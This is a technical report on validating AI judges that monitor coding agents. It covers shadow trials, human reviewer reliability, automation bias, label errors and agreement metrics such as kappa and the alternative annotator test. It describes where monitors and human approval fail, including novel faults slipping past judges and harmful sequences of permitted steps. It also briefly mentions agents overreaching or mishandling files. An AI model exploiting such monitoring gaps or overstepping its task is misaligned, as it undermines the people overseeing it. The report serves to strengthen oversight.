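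An exempt group makes sense only where a faulty action does little harm. The judge with 0.1% false positives in the earlier example flags about 190 actions a day, 90 of them faulty. Exempting 5% would let through four or five faulty actions a day. Repairing the damage would take about 22 minutes if they overwrite scratch files, but about 72 hours if they delete shared branches. For branch deletions, the operator should keep blocking every flagged action and have people label the blocked commands from the record.

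### Harm during the trial

A judge in shadow mode can't block actions, so its mistakes have no effect, but the faulty actions it would have stopped also go ahead. If it would have stopped 90 a day, a 26-day trial lets 2,340 through.

Shadow mode lets fewer faults through if the old safeguards stay in place. Kwong and colleagues left the children's care unchanged, and Recidiviz has people read every output while its judge runs in parallel. Users of a coding agent can keep approving commands by hand while a judge runs silently. Keeping the judge silent then lets through only the faults that people miss and the judge would have caught.

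Where there are no old safeguards, a long trial may not be worthwhile. For the judge with 1% false positives and the branch deletions where a wrong block leads only to a two-minute question, blocking saves 1,407 hours a day if the test results hold on live traffic. Even if the false positive rate were 30%, it would still save about 440 hours a day, as long as people kept answering the questions carefully. The operator could reasonably start blocking early and measure the errors while the judge runs.

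If each wrong block instead ends an overnight job, the decision to block depends on the exact false positive rate. Blocking would save about 640 hours a day at a rate of 0.1% but lose about 6,550 at 1%. A rate measured on a test set can easily be off by that much, so a shadow trial is worth running here.

### Faults that never appear

If a serious fault occurs once every 30 days on average, a 26-day trial has a 42% chance of containing none. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* therefore bases the length of a silent trial on how often the outcome occurs and how far ahead the model predicts. The labels can also arrive late. According to Manapat, Stripe leaves out the most recent 60 days of payments when it trains a model, because cardholders may take weeks to notice fraud.

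Faults appear sooner when traffic is heavy, but people who check a random sample will still find very few. A shadow trial therefore measures false alarms much better than missed faults.

Planted faults and replayed incidents test a judge only partially, because a judge that catches known kinds of faults may still miss new ones. Wu's fixed rules caught all six examples of known faults and none of the four examples of new kinds.

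### Changes in behaviour once the judge can act

The number of flags in a shadow trial is only a rough guide to the number of blocks after launch, because a block changes what the agent does next. When Claude Code's judge blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach. In shadow mode, the agent isn't shown the verdict and continues from the result of the flagged action. The log might therefore contain ten flags for a series of deletions that a single block would have ended, or one flag where a blocked agent would have tried five more commands, some of them harder for the judge to assess.

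Once a judge can act, people may also check less carefully because they expect it to catch mistakes, or word their requests to avoid blocks. Poursoltan and colleagues conclude that silent use can establish how well a system performs locally, but not whether acting on its output improves results. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial can't directly show that a system saves pathologists time, because they never see its output.

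Gallifant and colleagues measured this effect separately after the silent trial by having 17 research staff label notes with and without the system's help, in random order. The help cut the median time per note from 428 to 242 seconds and improved accuracy, benefits the silent trial could not have shown.

Online services regularly see unexpected effects of this kind. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that its teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary measures, such as crash rates or the length of listening sessions. No offline evaluation had flagged those problems. The percentage doesn't apply to judges, because the experiments tested product changes, but it is a reason to keep measuring after a trial that found no problems.

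An operator can measure how blocking changes behaviour by turning it on for a random half of sessions and comparing harm, completed work and user complaints between the halves. The operator should randomise by session because one block can change everything the agent does afterwards.

### Whether a shadow period improves a launch

Nobody appears to have compared judges launched with a shadow period to judges launched without one. Kwong and colleagues, Gallifant and colleagues, and Wu each followed a single system and had no comparison group that skipped the shadow period. El Arab and colleagues found that trials of monitoring and oversight arrangements were largely absent even for clinical AI in general.

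The kidney trial shows that a silent phase can catch a serious failure before it affects anyone. It doesn't show how much harm this prevented, because doctors would probably have noticed quickly that the model flagged every kidney. A less obvious failure, such as the 68% false positive rate after the repair, might have gone unnoticed for longer.

A company with many judges could run the missing comparison by randomly assigning new judges to start either in shadow mode or with alerts or narrow blocking powers. It would then count the wrong blocks and missed faults in both groups over the same months. The count would have to begin on the first day of the shadow period to include faults that the judges in shadow mode flagged but did not stop.

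## How reliable the human check is

Every method so far for measuring or correcting a judge relies on the human verdict being right. But people also miss faults and object to acceptable work, and how often depends heavily on how they check.

### People approving commands one at a time

Anthropic compared people with auto mode's judge on the same dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment where the agent asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ever ran.

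| | Judge blocked | Judge allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the judge let through. Requiring a person's approval as well as the judge's would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

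People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the judge's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely cause, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw a dangerous command. Testers who click through quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would account for part of the drop.

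In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if 1 in 1,000 were dangerous. People also have more reasons to reject a plan, since a safe plan can still be a poor approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving more than growing trust.

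Uninformative approval prompts make the human check less reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that such prompts contributed to 31. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Reviewing commands one at a time also can't reveal that individually permitted steps form a harmful sequence. In a small test described in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers who saw the combined consequence of the pending action gave fewer unsafe approvals than reviewers who saw the same evidence as a log, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

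### Limits of the tester study

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. That difference alone is unlikely to reverse the result, because developers four times as vigilant would still have stopped only 54% of the commands.

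A more serious limit is that each tester saw only one dangerous command, always a clear case. Judges do much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant, as in the stress test with vague requests. The judge has to guess whether "clean up old branches" included the shared ones, which the user already knows. People might therefore do better relative to judges on these commands, but the study didn't test such commands.

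Anthropic also gives no false positive rate for the testers or the judge in this study, even though someone who refused every command would have scored 100%.

### Why a checked sample is different

The study is strong evidence against relying on people to approve every action. It is much weaker evidence against having people check a sample of finished work, because nearly all the conditions differ. The testers had their own task to complete, and each approval interrupted it. A reviewer of a sample has only the review to do and can spend five minutes on each item. At that rate, 200 items take about 17 hours to review, while checking 100,000 actions a day would take more than 8,000 hours daily.

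A mistake in approving an action can also do more harm than a mistake in labeling a sample. If a person wrongly approves a deletion, the files are gone, whereas mislabeling one item in a sample shifts the estimated error rate slightly, and a second reviewer may correct the label.

People catch more under easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by reading private messages. The 34 participants who decided whether to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and about 6% of the actions the task required. The session was short, faults were frequent and the descriptions were in plain language. But the people and tasks also differed from Anthropic's, so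 the comparison can't show which condition helped most.

Another 44 participants in Yan's study decided only on the ten actions that a model had escalated to them, including all seven cases of overreach. They approved the overreach 46% of the time. Some may have welcomed the extra help, since 84% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But excluding that case, the approval rate was still 40%, so even if a judge catches every fault, people may still approve the actions it flags.

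People also miss errors when they have a single item to check and plenty of time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete short tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, and the instructions warned that passing these checks did not prove the code correct. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to which labels need rechecking.

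Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Part of the extra time probably went into fixing the code, so this doesn't prove that slower checking would catch twice as many defects. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects, while beginners resolved 17%.

### Why people miss rare faults

A sample of passes is harder to check well because it contains very few faults. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes similar patterns among radiologists and airport security officers. These are visual tasks, and the effect may be smaller for people reading transcripts.

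If it does carry over, checking flags and passes in separate batches biases the results. Suppose a judge flags 350 of 500 faults, and reviewers miss 7% of the faults among the flags but 30% of those among the passes, where faults are rarer. They will confirm about 326 of the faults the judge flagged and find 105 of the 150 it missed. The judge's false negative rate will then appear to be 24% instead of 30%.

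Mixing the two groups in random order reduces this problem. In the earlier example with 100 flags and 100 passes, about 14% of the items reviewers see would contain a fault, compared with less than 2% in a batch of only passes. Mixing also keeps reviewers from inferring the judge's verdict from the batch.

### Deference to a machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

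An AI's wrong suggestion can strongly influence the person checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers first showed ten correct suggestions to make the system credible, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong, so the result doesn't directly predict what happens in a clinic.

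People seem to defer less after committing to a judgment of their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before seeing an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, the advice moved them across an important threshold 67 times, 29 from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong. The 38 harmful changes were 7% of all assessments, including those where the advice was correct, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' results.

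*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study of over 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine of ten disagreements. These figures are good evidence that experts' objections are worth having, but they don't include the AI errors that radiologists accepted.

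In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people accept wrong suggestions. They asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. When participants had to type in the correct value for any figure they flagged as wrong, they flagged fewer, which reduced false alarms but increased missed errors. A labelling form should therefore require as much effort to pass an item as to flag it.

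The type of error mattered more than any of these. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions. AI judges often apply written criteria like these definitions, so the people who check them need training on the criteria.

The most direct evidence for hiding the judge's verdict comes from Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They had 410 people assign themes to quotes from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. GPT-4's labels had an F1 score of 0.47 when measured against labels from people who had seen no suggestions, but the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

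Agreement among people also rose when the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance. The share of those labels that all five annotators of a quote chose was 8% without the highlighting and 38% with it. An operator who took agreement as a sign of quality would have preferred the influenced labels. The suggestions also changed the label counts, for example raising "basing decisions on data" from 4 of 200 quotes to 19.

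The task was subjective, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements. But a label that depends on the judge's verdict isn't an independent test of that verdict. An operator can still look for mistakes on either side by showing reviewers the judge's reasoning after they have recorded their labels, as long as the operator measures the judge against the original labels.

### How label errors distort a judge's error rates

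In this example, the judge from the earlier examples, with a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 10%, checks 10,000 items, of which 500 are faulty. The table shows what an operator would measure with three kinds of reviewers.

| Reviewers | Share labelled faulty | Measured false negative rate | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 5.0% | 30% | 10% |
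| Miss 10% of faults and object to 2% of acceptable items, independently of the judge | 6.4% | 48% | 10.3% |
| Accept the judge's verdict in half the cases where it is wrong | 9.0% | 8% | 5.2% |

In the second row, reviewers wrongly label 190 acceptable items as faulty. The judge correctly passes 171 of them, and each counts as a miss. With these labels, even a perfect judge would appear to miss 30% of faults. In the third row, reviewers repeat half of the judge's mistakes, which then count as successes, so the judge looks far better than it is. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes the same general pattern, in which independent label errors commonly make a classifier look worse and strongly shared errors make it look better.

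The distortion depends on the base rate. If half the items were faulty, the measured false negative rate with the reviewers in the second row would be 31%, close to the true rate, but the measured false positive rate would be 16% instead of 10%.

If the operator knows the reviewers' own error rates, it can correct for independent errors. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas for medical tests. The first step works like the Rogan–Gladen correction, with the reviewers in place of the judge. Their sensitivity is 0.90 and their specificity 0.98, so the true fault rate is

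(0.064 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 5%

The judge flagged 1,300 items, and reviewers labelled 334 of these faulty. The same step gives (334 − 0.02 × 1,300) / 0.88 = 350 real faults among the flags. The judge therefore caught 350 of the 500 real faults, which gives the correct false negative rate of 30%. This method doesn't work if reviewers have seen the judge's verdicts, because their error rates then depend on those verdicts.

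### Items with more than one defensible label

Two experts can disagree without either making a mistake. A reply may be rude in one setting and friendly in another, or the criterion may not cover the case. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish real differences of interpretation from lapses of attention and from the effect of making people choose one answer when they find several reasonable.

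Forcing reviewers to choose one answer for ambiguous items can lead an operator to pick the wrong judge. Suppose 20 of 100 items are ambiguous. One judge gets all 80 clear items right but resolves the ambiguous ones differently from the reviewers, so it agrees with them on 80% of items. Another gets 10 clear items wrong but happens to resolve the ambiguous ones as the reviewers do, so it agrees with them on 90%. An operator who compares agreement rates would pick the second judge, even though it made 10 real errors and the first made none.

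Guerdan and colleagues instead let raters select every answer they consider reasonable. In the final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they tested 9 commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Making raters pick a single answer sometimes led to the selection of a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with the fuller labels. For a judge that only flags or passes items, reviewers need just one extra option, "either verdict is defensible". The operator can then report results on the clear items separately and set a policy for the rest.

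Some labelling produces less disagreement. Yan had three people classify 120 software tools by what they could do, such as deleting or spending, and their agreement was 0.88 or higher on measures where 1 is perfect. Schroeder and colleagues had annotators decide which themes a personal story contained, and agreement was only low to medium. Low agreement may come from vague criteria, a subjective question or careless reviewers, and the operator has to read the disputed items to find out which.

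### Criteria that change during labelling

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for the problem that people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria partly by grading. They watched nine industry practitioners use a tool for building automatic graders. The practitioners added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, reinterpreted existing criteria and changed earlier grades.

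In a task to extract names from social media posts, two participants began by failing any output that contained an entry other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One of them also reported giving an acceptable output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades.

This kind of drift can look like an error by the judge. Suppose reviewers label 100 items under the strict rule and find 30 faulty, then label 100 similar items under the lenient rule and find 15 faulty. A judge that applies the lenient rule perfectly will flag 15 in each group. When scored against the combined labels, it appears to miss 15 of 45 faults, a false negative rate of 33%.

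Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would settle on fixed criteria given more time, because they adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model will produce different outputs. The study had nine participants using one tool, so it can't establish how common or large such shifts are. But an operator has reason to review the criteria whenever the system being judged changes.

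Standards can also shift without anyone deciding to change them. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to put borderline cases in it that they had previously left out. If a company's agents improve and serious faults become rare, reviewers may therefore start to flag trivial ones, which would make the measured fault rate fall less than the true one.

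### A labelling procedure

These findings suggest the following steps. Nobody appears to have tested them together on AI judges.

1. Several reviewers grade a small pilot batch, discuss their disagreements and revise the criteria. The operator then freezes the wording and has them relabel the pilot items or discards those items.
2. The operator draws random samples of flags and passes, shuffles them together and hides the judge's verdicts. It records how likely each item was to enter the sample, so that it can weight the results later.
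3. Two people label each item without seeing each other's answers. They can mark it as faulty, acceptable or defensible either way.
4. A third person, who also can't see the judge's verdict, decides the items on which the two disagree.
5. Some items have known answers, so that the operator can measure the reviewers' own errors.
6. Reviewers work in short sessions.

Double labelling helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each person misses 10% of faults and marks 2% of acceptable items as faulty, as in the second row of the table on label errors. A third person settles their disagreements and is right 90% of the time. If all errors are independent, the final labels miss about 3% of faults and mark about 0.4% of acceptable items as faulty. The judge's measured false negative rate then falls from 48% to 35%, compared with a true rate of 30%, and the third person reviews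 only about 5% of items.

The gain will be smaller in practice because both reviewers will miss some of the same subtle faults, and those never reach the third person. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies disagree on whether a second searcher reduces misses of rare targets.

The operator should keep both original labels as well as the final one. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of AI for reading brain scans, kept only the consensus label. The researchers therefore couldn't calculate how often their readers had agreed and had to estimate the effect of label errors from assumed error rates.

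Planted cases show how well reviewers are doing and may also make them more alert. Airport screening software already adds images of fictitious weapons to scans of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students searching for a letter that appeared in 10% of images. Adding planted cases with feedback increased the share of real targets the students found, with almost no change in false alarms. But the students improved mainly on targets that resembled the planted ones, so an operator should plant varied examples of the faults it most needs to find.

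Caruso and colleagues report that people who learn the result of every trial become more reluctant to report rare targets, because the feedback confirms how rare the targets are. Giving feedback only on the planted cases avoids this.

The planted set needs acceptable items too, because even a small rate of wrong objections badly distorts the results when faults are rare. It also has to be fairly large, because a reviewer who catches 45 of 50 planted faults could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The operator must remove all planted items before estimating the fault rate of the traffic.

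Alertness may fade quickly between planted cases. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups are small, but the results suggest spreading planted cases throughout a session instead of putting them all at the start.

There is no established limit for the length of a review session. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. Breaks might reduce this drift. The drop after 50 prompts in Anthropic's study was seen in people approving commands during other work, so it doesn't give an item limit for dedicated reviewers. An operator can set its own limit by comparing the share of planted faults that reviewers catch early and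 late in their sessions, and ending sessions before that share falls.

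## Agreement targets and what they guarantee

Once people have labelled a sample, the operator has to decide how closely a judge must match their labels. The simplest target is a minimum share of items on which the judge and the people agree, but when faults are rare, a judge that finds none of them can score higher than one that finds most. Suppose people label 1,000 items and find 50 faulty. A judge that never flags anything agrees with them on 95% of items. A judge that catches 40 of the faults and wrongly flags 60 acceptable items agrees on only 93%, although it is far more useful.

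Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge would agree with people if it placed the same number of flags at random. The useful judge flags 10% of items and people label 5% faulty, so both would flag an item by chance 0.5% of the time and both would pass it 85.5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 86%, and kappa is (0.93 − 0.86) / 0.14 = 0.5. For the judge that never flags, chance agreement is 95%, the same as its actual agreement, so kappa is 0.

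*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) found the same problem in real data. The study used pairs of sentences that test language models' grammar, with one sentence in each pair labelled as acceptable. People rejected the label on 19 of 348 English pairs. Three language models, asked to choose the better sentence, agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than panels of five people did (93.4%). Accepting every label without reading the sentences would have given about 94.5% agreement. The models caught only 9% to 20% of the faulty labels, while one person caught 47%.

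### What kappa hides

Kappa exposes a judge that never flags anything, but it doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed faults. The table adds a lenient judge to the 1,000-item example.

| Judge | Faults caught (of 50) | Acceptable items flagged (of 950) | Agreement | Kappa | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Strict | 40 | 60 | 93% | 0.5 | 20% | 6.3% |
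| Lenient | 18 | 2 | 96.6% | 0.5 | 64% | 0.2% |

The strict and lenient judges have the same kappa, but one misses a fifth of the faults and the other misses nearly two thirds.

Kappa also changes with the base rate. With the same error rates, the strict judge would have a kappa of 0.74 if half the items were faulty and 0.10 if 1 in 200 were. A team that required 0.6 could therefore approve the judge on a balanced test set and reject it on live traffic.

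### Which target suits which use

Raw agreement works well when the two verdicts are about equally common and the two kinds of error are equally harmful, as when a judge picks the better of two responses shown in random order. Kappa is most useful for comparing two human reviewers, because neither reviewer's labels are treated as the correct answers.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends evaluating judges that compare models' fault rates by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) or balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). Both metrics rank judges in the same order. If two models' true fault rates differ by some amount, the shares of their outputs that a judge flags differ by J times that amount, so a higher J preserves more of the real difference.

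One of their examples has 1,000 items, 83 of them violations. Judge A catches 63 violations and wrongly flags 133 acceptable items. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B scores higher on raw accuracy and kappa (0.42 against 0.38), but A scores higher on Youden's J (0.61 against 0.49).

Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, but its advantage for estimating rates is small. J doesn't account for random variation, and A's additional flags make its counts noisier. A judge's correlation with the human labels determines how much it can improve an estimate based on them, and that correlation is 0.43 for A and 0.42 for B. In a review queue, A would find 16 more violations than B but raise 64 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the reviewers' time and how much harm a missed violation does.

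A queue therefore needs separate limits on the two error rates. So does enforcement, and there the operator can derive the limit on false positives from the cost rule for blocking. With a base rate b, a false negative rate m, a cost B for a wrong block and a cost M for a missed fault, blocking saves more than it costs if the false positive rate is below

[b / (1 − b)] × (1 − m) × (M / B)

In the earlier example of deleting shared branches, 1 action in 1,000 is faulty and the judge catches 90% of the faults. If a wrong block ends an overnight job, the limit on wrong blocks is about 0.18%. If it leads only to a two-minute question, the limit is about 43%. No single pass mark could suit both cases, even though the judge and the action are the same.

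### Matching the agreement between people

Another common target is for the judge to agree with people as well as people agree with each other. It accounts for the task's difficulty and suits a judge that replaces one of several human labellers. However, the target is low when people agree poorly. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models give up correct positions under challenge, two people had a kappa of only 0.395 on 30 shared items, and the judge's kappa with them was 0.405 to 0.469. The judge met this target, but that doesn't make its verdicts reliable.

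The comparison can also favour the judge if the tester scores it against a consensus. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with the combined labels of five experts, but compared the experts with each other in pairs. The judges' kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 all fell within the range for pairs of experts.

Suppose five experts each give the right yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them would agree on 82% of items, and the majority of all five would be right about 99% of the time. A judge that is right about 83% of the time would also agree with that majority on 82% of items, so it would seem as good as an expert despite making nearly twice as many errors. A fair test also compares the judge with individual experts. This study did so and found kappas of 0.66 to 0.88.

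### Where the usual pass marks come from

Many teams describe a kappa above 0.6 as "substantial" agreement. The label comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which divided the scale into steps of 0.2, from "slight" to "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists had classified two groups of patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists' kappas were only about 0.2 for one group and 0.3 for the other.

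Researchers still use these labels for AI judges. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI models, describes its judge's kappa of 0.71 as substantial under this convention. It also reports a kappa of 0.76 between people, which is a more informative comparison than the label because it comes from the same task. The teaching text *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* says that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment, and it lists a rival scale on which the same range is labelled "good".

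Another pass mark, 0.70, comes from automated essay scoring. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) traces current practice to *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). The machine's scores must reach at least 0.70 against human scores on either correlation or weighted kappa, an agreement measure that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The machine's agreement with people must also be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two people. If two people reach 0.85, the machine needs more than 0.75.

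The 0.70 target is partly a convention. A correlation of 0.70 means that the machine accounts for about half the variation in human scores, since 0.70 squared is 0.49, but the choice of half is arbitrary. For an operator estimating an average, this correlation lets a judge roughly double the effective number of human labels, since 1 / (1 − 0.49) is about 2. It doesn't show whether the judge can be trusted to block an action.

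A machine can have an agreement score well above 0.70 and still predict poorly. Casabianca and colleagues report a test question on which the machine had a weighted kappa of 0.86, but its scores removed only 25% of the squared error in predicting the average score that many human raters would give.

For AI judges, SkillsMP's *Validate Evaluator*, a copy of instructions by the evaluation consultant Hamel Husain, sets a target of below 10% for both error rates and a limit of 20%. It gives no derivation for either figure. A judge with both error rates at 10% would nearly meet the target, but on 100,000 actions, 100 of them faulty, it would raise 10,080 flags, of which 90 would be correct. Checking them at five minutes each would take 840 hours.

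Husain's general guide, *AI Evals* on hamel.dev, avoids this problem because it sets no universal figure. It advises teams to base the acceptable rate for each error on its consequences. Teams can still use the 90% figure as a signal to keep improving a judge's prompt.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace a fixed pass mark with a statistical comparison. Their test asks whether a judge represents a group of human annotators about as well as one of its members does:

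1. At least three people label a random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels the same items.
2. The tester sets one person aside. For each item, the tester compares how well that person and the judge match the remaining people.
3. The tester calculates the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
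4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε.
5. The tester repeats this for every person and adjusts the results for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the tester sets aside Maria, one of three annotators. On 80 of 100 items, Maria and the judge match the other two annotators equally well. Maria does better on 12 and the judge on 8, so Maria does at least as well as the judge on 92% of items, and the judge does at least as well as Maria on 88%. With a margin of 0.2, the judge wins clearly. With a margin of 0.1, it doesn't win, because the sample is small enough that the true gap could be 10 points or more, even though the measured gap is 4.

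Calderon and colleagues suggest margins of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is larger for experts because replacing them saves more money and effort. The judge therefore gets the largest allowance where human judgment is most valuable, which is reasonable for labelling research data but risky for approving dangerous commands. In their experiments on ten datasets, the choice of margin strongly affected the result, with almost every model failing at margins below 0.05 and almost every model passing above 0.3.

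On nine of the datasets, at least one of the six models passed at the recommended margins with some prompting method. Results also varied within a dataset. On skin-lesion images, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape features, so an operator should test each criterion separately.

### A silent judge can pass

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always gives the most common label can pass their basic test. In the 1,000-item example, suppose three reviewers agree on every item. Each reviewer beats the silent judge on the 50 faulty items and ties with it on the other 950. The silent judge still passes, because the 5-percentage-point gap is smaller than even the margin for crowd workers.

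They correct this by weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. Each faulty item then counts as 20 and each acceptable one as about 1.05, so the two groups have equal total weight. When the reviewers are unanimous, the weighted gap is the average of the judge's two error rates. It is 50 points for the silent judge, 32 for the lenient one and 13 for the strict one. Only the strict judge would pass with the margin for experts, and none would pass with the margin for crowd workers.

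Weak annotators can also make the test too easy, so Calderon and colleagues ask testers to report how well the annotators agreed, and to use smaller margins and more items when agreement is low. A team with only one trusted expert can recruit less qualified people and test whether the judge matches the expert about as well as these recruits do. This variant is relevant to many companies, since hamel.dev recommends a single expert for most small and medium-sized ones. A team could abuse it just as easily, by recruiting people who do the task badly.

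The original test also requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's and measures how agreement within the group changes, repeating this many times on resampled items. By default, a judge passes if the results show with 95% confidence that it increases disagreement by less than 10%.

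This version corrects for chance agreement, so it is harder for a silent judge to pass. In the 1,000-item example, if three reviewers agreed on every item, replacing one with the silent judge would cut agreement from 1 to about 0.48. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of 201 judge-dataset combinations, or 47% when each judge used its best prompting method.

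Both tests establish whether a judge can replace a typical annotator, but a typical annotator may miss too many faults to run a queue or block actions. A pass also doesn't show that the judge's remaining errors are random. In Tang and Qu's study, other language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the correctly labelled pairs that the main AI filter flagged than on the pairs it accepted. Removing everything the filter flagged raised those models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs had no effect.

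### A target met on a small sample

A judge that gets 45 of 50 items right scores 90%, but its true rate could be from about 79% to 96%. If all 50 items are faulty, a judge with a true catch rate of 85% has a 22% chance of catching at least 45, and one with a true rate of 90% has a 38% chance of catching fewer than 45.

As in a shadow trial, the operator should compare the target with the worse end of the interval. With 50 faulty items and a target of 90%, the judge would have to catch all 50 to pass. A judge with a true catch rate of 95% would pass only 8% of the time. The test would need about 140 faulty items to give that judge a better than even chance of passing.

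Common advice on sample sizes falls short of this. SkillsMP suggests about 100 labelled examples, half of them faulty, with roughly 40% reserved for the final test, so the test would include about 20 faulty examples. A judge that catches 18 of these could have a true catch rate from 70% to 97%. The guide at hamel.dev suggests 100 to 200 labels for each kind of fault, with 30 to 50 faulty examples in the final test where possible. Samples of these sizes can reveal a bad judge but are too small to establish that a good judge's true catch rate exceeds 90%.

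### Tuning a judge to the target

A target gives the team a reason to optimise the number it measures, and optimising raw agreement can make the judge worse. Removing a group of flags raises agreement if more than half of them are wrong, so a team could raise the strict judge's score from 93% to 95% by removing all its flags.

Separate limits on the error rates prevent this, but the team can still fit the judge to the particular examples in its test. According to hamel.dev, those examples influence the judge each time the team uses their results to change the prompt or choose a model, even if the examples never appear in the prompt.

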